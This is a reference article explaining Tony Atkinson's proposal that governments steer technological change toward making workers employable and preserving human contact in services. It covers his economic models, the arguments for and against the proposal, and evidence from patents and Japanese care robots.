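# Tony Atkinson's proposal that governments steer technological change toward employable workers and human services

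## What Atkinson proposed

Tony Atkinson (1944–2017) was a British economist who worked on inequality, poverty and public finance. His 1970 paper on measuring inequality changed how economists approach the subject, according to Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*. He later taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) and headed Nuffield College, Oxford. In 2015 he published *Inequality: What Can Be Done?*, a book with fifteen proposals for narrowing income gaps in rich countries. In the first, he proposed that governments take an interest in the direction of technological change, as distinct from its speed. Direction here means which kinds of work, skill or capital new technology makes more productive. He wanted governments to favour innovation that makes workers more employable and keeps human contact in services.

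### The textbook account

Economics textbooks usually explain rising inequality by supply and demand. In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between technology, which raises employers' demand for skilled workers, and education, which raises the supply of them. When demand grows faster than supply, the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widens. Later economists added globalisation to the explanation, because cheap goods from low-wage countries push down the prices of what unskilled workers in rich countries make, and therefore their wages. On this account, the natural remedy is more education and training, which increases the supply of skilled workers.

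Atkinson had disputed this account for years. In UNU-WIDER's *Is Rising Income Inequality Inevitable?*, he called it the "Transatlantic Consensus". One of his objections was that the timing did not fit. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0 per cent, when everyone has the same income, to 100 per cent, when one person has all of it. In *Can we reduce income inequality in OECD countries?*, Atkinson (2015) pointed out that between 1978 and 1990 the coefficient rose by 10 percentage points in Britain and by about 3 in the United States, although both countries faced much the same technology and world trade. After 1990 the British figure levelled off.

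In the same paper he added something the textbook diagram lacks, a rule for how supply and demand move over time. Suppose demand shifts towards skilled workers at a constant rate *g*. Suppose also that the supply of skilled workers grows whenever the wage premium for skill exceeds the cost of getting an education, and grows faster the wider that gap is, with a speed of response *b*. The premium stops rising once supply grows as fast as demand, that is, when

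*b* × (premium − cost of education) = *g*

so it settles at the cost of education plus *g*/*b*. Skill-biased technology therefore produces a step up in inequality, after which the premium stays high but stops climbing. Education policy works by raising *b*, and Atkinson said he fully supported it. He added that governments can influence *g* as well, because people decide which techniques to develop. The formula is a sketch, and he put no numbers on either term. But it shows why he thought education was only part of the answer. In the book he called investment in education and training "important and complementary" to his own measures, a remark that Kanbur (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and What Can Be Done About Inequality*, quotes, and explained that he had concentrated on ideas with fewer advocates.

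### The wording

Atkinson put an early version of the proposal first in a list of twelve in *After Piketty?* (2014), an article that took Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* as its starting point. He wrote that the direction of technological change "should be an explicit concern of policy-makers", who should encourage "innovation that increases the employability of workers, notably by emphasizing the human dimension" of services. In the book's version, which his website reproduces as *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality'*, he kept the first half but reworded the second to call for innovation "in a form that increases the employability of workers and emphasises" the human side of service.

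The book replaced the 2014 phrase "notably by" with "and". In 2014, personal service was the chief means of making workers employable, whereas in the book it is a separate aim alongside employability. For example, software that relieves nurses of paperwork so that they can spend the time with patients might not increase demand for nurses. It would then have a weak claim to support under the 2014 wording, but a stronger one under the book's, where the added contact counts in itself. Read strictly, the "and" would also exclude a tool that makes factory technicians more productive but has nothing to do with service, though Atkinson is unlikely to have meant this.

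Atkinson did not make this change consistently, so little can be concluded from it. The February 2015 paper on OECD countries omits services from the proposal. The slides for his LSE lecture that April and his book *Inequality* (Atkinson 2015) both return to "emphasising the human dimension", without "notably by". Kanbur also quotes the proposal in nearly that form.

"Explicit concern" is the mildest phrase in the proposal. Governments already affect the direction of technology when they pay for research, and Atkinson complained that they do so without asking who gains and who loses. On page 120 of the book, in a passage that Kanbur quotes, he wrote that when ministers make decisions supporting innovation, "the government should explicitly consider the distributional implications", and added, "It is not evident that this happens at present." At a 2015 lecture in Trento, an audience member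 asked how he would restrict the kinds of technology that people may invent. In *Inequality*, the recording of that lecture, Atkinson replied that he did not necessarily want to inhibit such change, but wanted its implications discussed. This part of the proposal resembles an impact assessment. The rest goes further, since a government that encourages one form of innovation has to prefer it to another.

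Atkinson used "employability" to mean how far workers remain worth hiring. He applied the word to the effects of the equipment and methods that employers adopt, which can make a worker more or less worth hiring even if the worker's skills stay the same. In most policy debate, employability instead means something a person acquires, usually by training. Atkinson gave no formal measure, and he used the idea to cover several things that do not always change together, including the number of jobs, the level of pay and the output of each worker.

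The "human dimension" of a service is contact with a person, such as company, reassurance or advice. Atkinson thought that customers value this contact and that it also provides work, which is why his proposal mentions it in the same sentence as making workers more employable. Less of a service can be automated when it needs a person.

### Changing incomes before tax

Most of the book's later proposals use taxes and benefits, such as a top income tax rate of 65 per cent, a tax on inheritances received and a higher child benefit. Proposal 1 belongs to a smaller group that would change market incomes, the wages and profits people receive before taxes and benefits. Atkinson placed it under "employment and wages" in the LSE slides, next to a target for unemployment, guaranteed public jobs and a national pay policy. Kanbur thought perhaps none of the fifteen proposals was more radical. He observed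 that economists normally take technical change as given, work out its effects on wages and jobs, and then propose taxes and transfers to offset the harm.

Atkinson told the interviewer Lynn Parramore, in *So What Can We Do About Inequality?*, that taxes and transfers were "only, at best, part of the solution". One reason was how much taxes would have to rise. Britain's Gini coefficient had gone from about 25 per cent in the 1960s to about 35 per cent. In 2015, an interviewer for the magazine Prospect cited Atkinson's book as saying that returning to the old level would require raising income tax by 16 per cent. In Trento, Atkinson himself put the figure at 20 percentage points, enough to take a 20 per cent rate to 40, and said a finance minister would need to be extremely courageous to announce it.

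A footnote in Atkinson's paper on OECD countries gives the arithmetic behind the lower figure and suggests where the higher one came from. Under a simple tax at rate *t*, a person with market income *Y* keeps (1 − *t*)*Y* and receives a flat payment that is the same for everybody. The flat payment leaves the gaps between people as they were, while the tax shrinks each gap by the factor (1 − *t*). The Gini coefficient measures gaps relative to average income, so the calculation must also allow for the fact that average disposable income is lower than average market income. Atkinson set the ratio at 0.8, on the assumption that public services such as health and defence absorb the rest. With a Gini coefficient of 50 per cent for market incomes, this gives

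fall in Gini = 0.5 × rise in tax rate ÷ 0.8

A fall of 10 points then requires a 16-point rise in the tax rate. Without the 0.8, which amounts to assuming that the government returns every pound of revenue in cash, the required rise is 20 points. Atkinson did not explain the Trento figure, but it probably came from this calculation. Both versions hold market incomes fixed, so neither accounts for people earning or reporting less when the tax rate rises.

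His full package of taxes and benefits was more varied than a single rate rise, and he had costed programmes of this kind for Britain. The LSE slides contain an estimate that they would lower the Gini coefficient by 4 percentage points, a large change by historical standards but less than half of its rise. The rest of the reduction would have to come from measures that act on market incomes, including the technology proposal, but the slides contain no estimate for these.

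Even on Atkinson's own account of the past, it is uncertain how much of the remainder technology policy could supply. He told Prospect that cuts to pensions and unemployment benefit probably explained a substantial part of Britain's rise in inequality in the 1980s, and those cuts had little to do with technology. He also warned, in a note to *After Piketty?*, that a larger labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) does not necessarily make household incomes more equal. That depends on which households receive the extra wages.

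### The levers

Public research funding is the most direct means Atkinson named, because the state already chooses which research to pay for. In *How to Spread the Wealth* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), he argued that governments should consider employment and other social needs when they allocate research money, and suggested shifting priority from driverless cars to technology that helps elderly people stay in their homes. His paper on OECD countries adds industrial policy, or government support for particular sectors, as another instrument whose effects on distribution ministers should consider.

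Governments can influence which technologies become possible by funding research, and which ones providers use by buying services. Atkinson told Prospect that if a government commissioning a service required a person to deliver it, this would affect wages and the demand for labour. A government could do this without forecasting which inventions will succeed, because it would only have to decide what it was buying.

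The state is also a large employer, and Atkinson gave public employment "an important role to play". How productive public workers are depends partly on what the public wants from them. If it values personal contact, a care worker who stops to talk is producing something, and the case for replacing that worker with a machine weakens. Atkinson concluded that the austerity cuts of the time, where they stripped out the personal element of services, helped to switch income from workers to capital. He also recognised that his proposal for a living wage could work against his aim, since critics would say it speeds the replacement of workers by robots. For this reason he proposed guaranteed public employment for everyone who seeks it.

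The last lever is bargaining power, which can influence decisions inside private firms that research grants and public contracts do not reach. Atkinson borrowed the term countervailing power from the American economist J. K. Galbraith, who used it to mean organised strength, such as that of trade unions, that offsets the market power of firms. Proposal 2 in the book would bring distribution into competition policy, give unions a legal framework in which they can represent workers "on level terms", and set up a Social and Economic Council that includes employers, unions and other non-governmental bodies. Atkinson linked this to technology, writing that policy can influence the direction of change by routes other than science policy. In a note citing the economists Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante, he conceded that biased technological change may itself have weakened the unions. If so, bargaining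 power is least effective as a lever where a government most needs it.

Atkinson wrote in *After Piketty?* that reducing inequality is as much a matter for the science minister as for the minister in charge of social protection. He makes the point more broadly in the book, saying that a government seeking to reduce inequality "has to involve the whole cabinet of ministers" (p. 119, quoted by Kanbur), since departments with no usual connection to social justice have much of the influence over technology.

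### What he left unspecified

Several of the fifteen proposals are precise enough to draft as law. They include a top tax rate of 65 per cent and an overseas aid target of 1 per cent of national income. Proposal 1, on technology, has no figures. Atkinson acknowledged in *After Piketty?* that the paper did not attempt specific numbers or detailed costings for any of his measures. He later supplied them for taxes and benefits, but he set no budget for technology and did not say what share of public research spending should support innovation that favours employable workers and human services.

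Atkinson also did not name an agency to carry out Proposal 1. Proposal 4 gives the Social and Economic Council a part in agreeing a code of practice on pay, but Proposal 1 refers only to "policy-makers". Involving the whole cabinet makes the question every minister's concern, but it doesn't establish who decides when, say, a science ministry and an employment ministry disagree about a grant.

The lack of a measure of employability is a bigger problem than either of these, because without one officials cannot rank technologies. Suppose one project would create many low-paid jobs in home care and another would raise the pay of a smaller number of technicians. Both would make some workers more worth hiring, but Atkinson offered no way to weigh the number of jobs against their pay, or either against the quality of the service. He also offered no procedure for estimating such effects before a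 technology exists. When the questioner in Trento asked how steering could be made feasible, Atkinson granted that many original ideas come from unplanned scientific developments, and answered with examples of good and bad substitution of machines for people.

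## Why Atkinson thought technology could and should be steered

Atkinson's case for steering technology combines three claims: people choose which technologies to develop, those who choose have different interests from the rest of society, and markets may supply too little of the human contact that customers value. The first claim has the most support from economic theory. Atkinson argued for the third mainly by example.

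### How firms choose what to improve

Atkinson told Prospect that as a student in the 1960s he had learned from economists working on "induced technological change", the theory that firms choose which technologies to improve in response to costs and profits. The British economist John Hicks stated the basic idea in 1932. If labour becomes more expensive relative to machinery, for example, people have a reason to invent ways to use less of it.

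In 1964 Charles Kennedy turned the idea into a model, which the economist Daron Acemoglu (2015), in *Localised and Biased Technologies*, sets out and criticises. A firm can raise the productivity of its workers or of its machines, but faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Kennedy assumed that firms pick the combination that cuts their costs fastest. If *s* is the share of machines in total costs, then

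rate of cost reduction = (1 − *s*) × improvement in workers' productivity + *s* × improvement in machines' productivity

If wages make up 70 per cent of a firm's costs, a 1 per cent improvement in workers' productivity cuts costs by 0.7 per cent, while the same improvement in machines cuts them by 0.3 per cent. The firm therefore has more reason to improve workers' productivity. If machines come to account for more of its costs, it shifts its effort towards improving machines.

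Acemoglu finds Kennedy's rule hard to justify, because a firm should care about its profits over time and not only about how fast its costs are falling now. Economists of the 1960s could not easily replace it with a rule based on profits, because their models of perfect competition could not handle increasing returns to scale, where doubling everything more than doubles output. A firm has increasing returns when it chooses its technology as well as its workers and machines. Directed technical change, the modern version of the theory, dates from the late 1990s and avoids the problem by separating inventors from producers. In this theory, inventors hold a monopoly on each new machine, sell it to producers, and work on whichever machines will earn them the most.

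In the modern theory, technology tends to shift in favour of whichever kind of worker becomes more plentiful. If employers can substitute easily enough between skilled and unskilled workers, an increase in the number of skilled workers can even raise their relative pay in the long run. Atkinson's formula for the skill premium instead assumes that demand for skill grows at a rate *g* that does not depend on how many people get an education. If *g* rises as more people get one, education narrows the pay gap by less than the formula implies, and governments have more reason to act on *g* directly.

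Atkinson contributed to this literature in 1969 with "A New View of Technological Change", a short article he wrote with Joseph Stiglitz. Economists at the time usually assumed that technical progress raises productivity whatever mix of capital and labour a firm uses. Atkinson and Stiglitz thought it more plausible that progress improves the technique in use, and perhaps a few similar ones, while leaving the rest as they were. A better combine harvester, for example, doesn't help a farmer who reaps by hand. Much of this progress comes from learning by doing, as firms get better at whatever they already do, but the results of research are also specific to one process. Someone therefore has to answer a question that Acemoglu quotes from the article: "which technique should we improve?"

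Early choices matter because progress is localised. Techniques improve through use, so one that nobody uses can fall behind another that would have been no better given equal effort. A firm choosing between them considers its own profits and has little reason to count what other firms will learn from its experience. Kanbur points out that theory of this kind, from Kenneth Arrow's work to Atkinson and Stiglitz's, can justify intervention on grounds of efficiency as well as equality. Stiglitz (2015) later argued that unfettered markets are unlikely to choose the best level or direction of innovation. However, this does not show that markets err against workers in particular, since they might as easily neglect a technique that needs very little labour.

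Acemoglu also notes that Atkinson and Stiglitz never modelled where localised progress comes from. They relied mainly on learning by doing, although companies and governments spend heavily on deliberate research. He still thinks the idea could bear on the debate about technological unemployment. Employment has grown through 200 years of disruptive inventions, and many economists take this as evidence that it will keep growing. But that record is a poor guide if past progress improved techniques that raised wages and the demand for labour, and present progress is improving other techniques.

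In a 2015 interview with the social policy researcher Fran Bennett, Atkinson said that the forces behind technology come from companies and governments, not from "outer space". He told Prospect that technology is "very much within our control" because firms make the decisions about it. This goes further than the theory of induced innovation, in which thousands of firms respond separately to wages, prices and expected profits, and none of them sets the overall direction. A government can change what firms respond to, by the means described in the previous section, but it has to know which direction to encourage.

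### Workers, robots and owners

In *After Piketty?*, Atkinson used a small model to explain why owners of capital might prefer a different direction for technology from everyone else. He adapted it from a 2013 lecture by the American economist Lawrence Summers. Economists usually treat output as a function of capital and labour, so more capital makes workers more productive and raises wages. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Summers (2014) supposed that capital could also do exactly what workers do. Output and the capital share (the fraction of national income paid to owners of capital) would then rise, while wages would fall. He hesitated to call this a model and preferred the word "metaphor".

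Atkinson wrote the relationship as

*Y* = *F*(*K*₁, *AL* + *BK*₂)

where *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K*₁ is capital in its ordinary uses and *K*₂ is capital in the form of robots. *A* measures how much work each worker does, and *B* how much work each unit of robot capital does. If the wage is *w* and the return on capital is *r*, a unit of work costs *w*/*A* from a worker and *r*/*B* from a robot. Firms start to use robots when the two costs are equal, which happens once the ratio of the wage to the return, *w*/*r*, reaches *A*/*B*.

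Until then, the economy behaves as textbooks describe, and wages rise as capital accumulates. Afterwards, *w*/*r* cannot rise further, because firms would replace workers with robots if it did. Atkinson thought this could explain both the rise in the capital share and the failure of economic growth to benefit wage-earners.

He gave no numbers, so the example here is this reference's own. Let *F* = *K*₁^(1/3) × (*AL* + *BK*₂)^(2/3), with one unit of labour, 20 units of capital, *A* = 10 and *B* = 0.5. Owners divide their capital so that it earns the same return in both uses, which puts about 13.3 units into ordinary equipment and 6.7 into robots.

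| | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots (*B* = 0) | 12.6 | 8.40 | 0.210 | 66.7% |
| Starting point (*A* = 10, *B* = 0.5) | 13.3 | 6.67 | 0.333 | 50.0% |
| Workers 25% more productive (*A* = 12.5) | 15.0 | 8.33 | 0.333 | 55.6% |
| Robots 25% more productive (*B* = 0.625) | 13.9 | 6.19 | 0.387 | 44.4% |

When robots arrive, output rises, the wage falls and capital takes a larger share, as Summers described. Atkinson was interested in how the wage then stagnates as capital grows. With these values of *A* and *B*, robots first become worth using when capital reaches 10 units. As capital grows from 10 to 20, output increases by a third, but the wage stays at 6.67 and the whole gain goes to owners.

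Raising workers' productivity by 25 per cent adds 1.7 to output, nearly three times as much as the same improvement in robots. But owners gain nothing from it, because robots set the price of a unit of work, and a worker who does 25 per cent more units earns 25 per cent more. Better robots lower the price of a unit of work, so the wage falls by 7 per cent while the return on capital rises by 16 per cent. Owners as a group would therefore prefer better robots, even though they add less to output.

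In the model, raising *A* comes closest to Atkinson's "employability", since it makes workers more worth hiring and moves some capital out of robots. But the model has no unemployment, so the benefit appears entirely in the wage.

The result depends on assuming that the amount of capital is fixed, that robots are already in use, and that the two improvements cost the same to develop. If robots were not in use, owners would share in the gains from more productive workers. With more than about 40 units of capital, better robots would add more to output than better workers, so the best choice for wages would no longer be the best for output. Owners may also have different interests. In a note, Atkinson mentions an alternative account by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in which owners of digital capital gain at the expense of owners of ordinary capital.

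A more serious difficulty is that owners do not choose as a group. Suppose a single firm could make either improvement and keep it to itself, while wages and the return on capital stayed at their starting values. It could use either its better workers alone or its better robots alone, and either way its costs would fall by about 14 per cent. Owners gain nothing from better workers only because competition drives up the wage once every firm has them, and a single firm has no reason to take that into account. So under perfect competition, the model explains why owners benefit from one direction but not why firms would choose it. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2022), in *The general equilibrium effects of localised technological progress*, give another reason for caution about inferring results from firms' choices. They studied an economy with many kinds of capital goods and found no obvious relation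 between the innovations that look profitable beforehand and the income distribution that follows.

Atkinson's own reason does apply to a single firm. Where owners' interests alone decide between raising *A* and raising *B*, he expected owners to replace labour "to reduce the possibility of future industrial conflict". *How to Spread the Wealth*, his article in the January/February 2016 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of a company that puts robots in its warehouses and develops drones to deliver its goods. The company would no longer depend on a workforce that wants decent pay and treatment. He used the same example in his lecture in Trento, where he said the company, which he had in mind but did not name, would probably be delighted.

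This motive is plausible, but Atkinson offered no evidence of how often it determines what firms invest in. Plans to replace workers can also provoke the strikes that a firm wants to avoid. The motive creates a problem for his own programme because he wanted stronger unions. If a union can claim part of any increase in output per worker, the firm keeps less of the gain from improving *A*, and robots become more attractive. Stronger unions would therefore help most where they also had a say in the firm's investments.

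Owning shares does not give workers such a say. Atkinson told Prospect that a mill owner once decided what went on in the mill. Today, he said, "you and I own the mill" through pension funds, but other people make the decisions. A warehouse worker with a pension might earn a little from the robots that replace her, but she has no vote on whether to install them. Atkinson thought governments should represent the interests that such decisions leave out. Unlike a firm, which counts wages as a cost, a government can count them as income for its citizens.

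### Human contact as part of the product

Atkinson's remaining argument starts from his observation in *After Piketty?* that customers usually buy a joint product, an object together with a service such as a smile, reassurance that the object will meet their needs, or advice on how to use it. He saw no reason to expect markets to produce the right mix when the seller cannot separate the two. In *Foreign Affairs* he applied the point to automation, arguing that customers may prefer to deal with a human but that there is no guarantee the market will convey this preference.

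His favourite example was meals on wheels, the British service that brings meals to housebound people. He admitted that delivery by drone was fanciful, but said it might well be the cheapest method. A drone would deliver the meal without the visit, which for many old people is an essential part of the service. In the robot model, counting the visit as output raises *A*, so a provider that counts only meals will automate too early.

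Atkinson thought some jobs should be automated. The RSA, a British charity where he lectured on inequality and technology, reported that he contrasted meals on wheels with a car paint shop. He thought robots should paint cars because the work is harmful. Car buyers never meet the painters, so they lose no human contact when robots do the work. But the robots do reduce demand for painters, so Atkinson was evidently willing to put workers' health ahead of keeping their jobs.

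Driverless taxis are a harder case. Atkinson told *Prospect* that *The Economist* had recently praised the prospect of a taxi ride without having to talk to the driver, and that he would regard this as "a loss of service, rather than a gain". Passengers disagree about this, and if enough of them want a driver, a taxi firm can offer one at a higher price. The RSA noted that shoppers already pay more for fair-trade and organic goods, and asked why there could not be a similar movement for human service. If most passengers then chose the cheaper driverless cab, the market outcome would accurately reflect their preference, even though Atkinson did not share it.

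His argument therefore depends on cases in which firms cannot sell human service at a premium, or in which the wrong person decides whether to buy it. He did not set these out, but he told Prospect that economists can show markets are efficient if no firm has market power, there is a full set of markets, and everyone has perfect information. The market for human service can fail to meet each of these conditions.

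People who receive meals on wheels often do not choose the supplier. If a local council pays for the meals and switches to drones, it saves money while the recipients lose company and have no other supplier to turn to. This is the clearest of Atkinson's cases. But because the buyer is a public body, Atkinson's idea of a contract that requires a person to deliver the meals would be enough, without steering research. Such contracts would also give inventors more reason to work on tools for visiting staff.

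The market for advice in shops fails in a different way. A customer can get help from a knowledgeable assistant and then buy the product more cheaply from a seller with no staff. The first shop pays for the assistant but loses the sale, so it may stop offering advice that its customers would have been willing to pay for. Atkinson attributed the problem to products whose parts the seller cannot sell separately. Here it matters just as much that customers can separate them, by taking the advice and buying the product elsewhere.

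Market power matters when one seller has to choose a single format for all its customers. Suppose the only supermarket in a small town spends an extra 50 pence per visit to staff its checkouts. Half the customers value staffed checkouts at £2 and the other half at nothing, so on average they are worth £1, twice what they cost. The supermarket charges everyone the same prices, and if it raises them to pay for staff, the customers who don't value staffed checkouts may start ordering online. It may therefore earn more by removing the staff, even though its customers as a whole would lose. In a city, the problem would largely disappear because a rival could open a staffed shop for those who want one.

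By the same reasoning, there can also be too much human contact. If every taxi comes with a talkative driver, passengers who would pay for silence have to put up with conversation. Joint products are therefore a reason to expect the wrong mix, but not necessarily too little service. Atkinson's phrase "the right mix" allows for this, although he gave no example of a customer who would be better off without the person providing the service.

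Atkinson's suggestion in *Foreign Affairs* about research money addressed both jobs and human service, because he expected driverless cars to reduce employment and expected technology that helps elderly people stay in their homes to increase demand for caregivers. The prediction about caregivers may not hold, because care homes employ them too and the effect depends on the device. A hoist that allows one carer to lift a patient safely makes that carer more productive, whereas a monitoring system can replace the carer's daily visit. Both help people stay at home, so a research programme with only that aim could fund either.

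## Whether governments can choose technologies well

Even a sympathetic reviewer in Prospect (*What we should really do about inequality*, 2015) called the proposal Atkinson's most interesting and original suggestion but doubted that governments could reshape technical progress to suit distributional concerns. Economists call it picking winners when a government backs a particular technology or firm in the belief that it will succeed. Atkinson's proposal is harder to carry out, because officials would have to judge both whether a technology will work and how it will affect workers.

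### Why officials might choose badly

Governments have often chosen badly. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) refers to "myriad examples" and cites reviews by Pack and Saggi (2006) and Hufbauer and Jung (2021). The newer studies he cites suggest that detailed direction from above works worst. Howell and colleagues found that traditional research contracts from the US Defense Department had become less effective over time, while more open-ended support produced more successful innovations. Branstetter, Li and Ren found that recent Chinese industrial policy had not made firms more productive. The convincing successes he lists, in South Korea and Finland, came from support for broad sectors such as heavy and chemical industry. All these studies judge policy by innovation or productivity, and officials who can predict those might still be poor at predicting effects on jobs.

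The uses of an invention are also hard to foresee. Acemoglu gives the example of the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose discoveries led to both synthetic fertiliser and the large-scale production of explosives. An official deciding whether to fund their research could not have chosen the fertiliser without the explosives. Chataway and Spisak, in *The Direction of Technological Change and Disparities*, acknowledge that innovation is unpredictable and that its side effects often cannot be assessed until they appear. They still think policy can influence its general direction, which is a weaker claim than saying that policymakers can predict what one invention will do.

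Interest groups can also take over a programme. If a ministry pays for innovation that makes workers more employable, firms will say their products do so, and officials will struggle to contradict them without a measure of employability. Workers can lobby too. The Prospect reviewer imagined taxi drivers holding back driverless cars, as they had mobilised against Uber, and the government protecting existing jobs instead of encouraging new ones as it had intended.

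Programmes can continue whether or not they work. Atkinson wanted research funders to favour technology that helps elderly people stay in their homes. One example is telecare, the alarms and sensors that let carers watch over people at home from a distance. English councils invested heavily in telecare while their social care budgets were shrinking. According to *Telecare at a crossroads*, the organisations that advise councils almost entirely overlooked the results of a large trial, the Whole System Demonstrator, and many of the councils' telecare managers were mistaken about what it had found.

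Finally, a country that slows a technology may end up importing it. If Britain gave up research on driverless cars, it could lose the engineering jobs to another country and later lose the driving jobs as well. The *Prospect* reviewer argued that an effective policy would have to be global, and saw no realistic chance of one. The RSA's *Inequality and technology* (2015), which welcomed much of Atkinson's lecture, also warned that trying to stop technological change would do economic harm. The objection is weaker for services that people must receive in person, because a council can insist that a human being deliver meals even if other countries develop machines to do it.

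Robert D. Atkinson, who is not related to the proposal and founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, is a different person from Tony Atkinson. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, he argues that governments which organise research around social goals divert it from growth and competitiveness. He accepts missions that serve both purposes, such as cheaper methods of building houses. He would ask of any proposed mission whether the problem deserves scarce public money, whether innovation policy is the best tool for it, and whether the promised economic gains will follow. The second question is a fair one to ask Tony Atkinson, because his own example of meals on wheels calls for a contract rather than a research grant.

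### The touchscreen

Atkinson replied that governments already choose technologies. In his Trento lecture, he pointed out that one of the inventors of the touchscreen had worked at the Royal Radar Establishment in Malvern, a British public body. In *After Piketty?*, he credits the economist Mariana Mazzucato with stressing that the public sector had supported much of the research behind commercial products. In a lecture extract published in the New Statesman's *New Times*, Mazzucato lists the internet, touch-screen displays, GPS and the Siri voice control as parts of the iPhone that came out of government-backed research programmes.

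Mazzucato (2022), in *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, adds that this support went well beyond basic science. American agencies also paid for applied research and helped finance young companies, and the government bought so many semiconductors that their cost fell. She argues that in new sectors such as biotechnology, private firms tended to invest only once they could clearly foresee returns.

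Her critics dispute how much the public money mattered. Nintil's blog post *The Entrepreneurial State* accepts that Apple had early government support, but argues that the company was already doing well and would probably have continued without it. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, denies that British subsidies produced the multi-touch screen, which recognises gestures such as pinching to zoom. Multi-touch came later than the Malvern touchscreen, so this objection does not apply to Atkinson's own example.

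The example shows that public money can influence which technologies exist, so a government with a research budget cannot be neutral. But Atkinson's argument also requires that officials can predict the effect on jobs, and the example does not show that anyone could have done so. The people who funded work at a radar laboratory were not deciding whether the world should have smartphones, let alone how smartphones would affect the employment of bank clerks or taxi drivers. Considering such effects helps only if officials' guesses are better than chance.

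Mazzucato recognises that public investment can fail, so she advises against relying on a few big projects. She wants governments to move from picking winners to "picking the willing". They would name a problem, support the many organisations prepared to work on it, and monitor the results throughout. Nobody would have to know in advance which solution will work. This approach suits problems with a clear finish, such as putting a man on the moon. An agency told to make workers more employable would find it harder to know which projects were succeeding and when to stop paying for the others.

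### Prices and car patents

A government can also change the prices that inventors face and leave the choice of technology to them. The best evidence that this works comes from the car industry. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, a 2016 article by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, followed individual firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. It classed patents for internal combustion engines as dirty and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. When firms faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, without officials having to choose between batteries and hydrogen.

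They also found that firms tend to continue with the kind of innovation they already do. Acemoglu's 2023 model includes a simple version of this path dependence. If *S* scientists work on a technology, then

number of new inventions = *η* × *S*^(1/(1 − *δ*))

where *η* is how productive the scientists are and *δ* measures how much they benefit from one another's work. If *δ* is zero, twice as many scientists produce twice as many inventions. If *δ* is one half, they produce four times as many. The more popular technology then becomes the more rewarding one to work on, much as the techniques already in use pull ahead in Atkinson and Stiglitz's theory.

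Path dependence strengthens the case for steering, because a temporary push can have a permanent effect. Chataway and Spisak describe earlier work by Acemoglu and colleagues in which clean technology, once subsidies have made it competitive, continues to improve without them. A programme that can end is also less likely to become one that nobody dares to close. However, path dependence also makes bad choices more harmful, because the effects of a push in the wrong direction would last too. The push may also have to be large. Aghion and colleagues used simulations to estimate how far carbon taxes would have to rise before clean technologies overtook dirty ones.

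With employability, as with clean energy, private costs can differ from social costs. Acemoglu argues that firms may automate too much because the wage they pay exceeds the social cost of labour, which is what society gives up when someone works. Suppose a worker costs a firm £15 an hour, and without the job she would be unemployed and spend the hour on something worth £10 to her. A machine that does her work for £12 an hour saves the firm £3 but costs society £2 more than she does. A subsidy of £5 for each hour of employment would correct the firm's choice. It would also give inventors a reason to develop tools for workers, and officials would not have to assess the machine.

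The resemblance is limited because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while the gap between the wage and the social cost of labour depends on local unemployment and may disappear where employers cannot find staff. A general subsidy would also protect jobs that Atkinson thought robots should do, such as painting cars, and would not account for the value of a carer's company.

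Acemoglu lists concern about inequality as a separate reason why markets may choose the wrong direction. He leaves it out of his estimates and concentrates on harms and profit margins that economists can in principle measure, because correcting those does not require a government to pick winners. This defence therefore does not extend to inequality, Atkinson's main reason for steering technology.

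### What governments have tried

Many governments now say that innovation should serve social goals, but few have applied this to work. The British innovation foundation Nesta compared the innovation strategies of ten countries, using documents published between 2012 and 2017. All ten had social as well as economic aims and set challenges for the environment. Nine set challenges for health, but only France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom set any for work. Only three countries had measures for less innovative service industries such as hospitality and retail, where much of the human contact that Atkinson valued takes place.

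Eight of the ten governments said they had involved citizens in setting priorities, though four of them mentioned only a consultation or similar activities before the strategy appeared. Nesta concluded that governments did not yet have a clear idea of how to carry out such policies, and that their strategies dealt poorly with trade-offs between goals. Because Nesta counted commitments in documents, its comparison cannot show whether any of those commitments changed what firms invented.

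Atkinson had wanted ministers to make a trade-off between two fields, but the British strategy of 2017 supported both by including the ageing society and the future of mobility among its four "grand challenges". The British government later put £34 million into research on making autonomous systems trustworthy. About Manchester, a local news site, reported that the money could help to develop robots that pick elderly people up after a fall or bring them food at mealtimes. A programme that officials could present as help for the elderly might therefore produce something close to the drone that Atkinson had warned about.

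### Care robots in Japan

Japan is the closest test of whether officials could have judged a care technology by its description. From 2013 its government subsidised the development of robots for tasks such as lifting residents, and in 2015 some prefectures began to help nursing homes buy them. The aim was to cope with a shortage of carers that officials expected to reach about 380,000 by 2025. A ministry that wanted to protect jobs and human contact might well have refused to fund anything called a care robot.

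Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 nursing homes in 2017, when 26 per cent of them used at least one robot. The most common type, found in 15 per cent of homes, monitored residents, for example by detecting falls or when someone got out of bed. Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures, whose plans ranged from no subsidised robots to more than one per nursing home. If generous prefectures did not differ from the rest in other ways that affect staffing, any difference in staff between their homes is due to the robots. The researchers found no significant differences in local labour market conditions and controlled for many of them.

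| Staff | Average per home | Estimated effect of having robots |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 42 | +28% |
| All nurses | 8 | +39% |
| All employees | 80 | +26% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | about 12 | roughly doubled |
| Nurses on non-regular contracts | about 2.5 | +78% |

Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Regulation alone does not explain why homes kept their carers. The rules required one carer or nurse for every three residents, but custodial homes had one for every 1.2 on average, so they could have cut staff.

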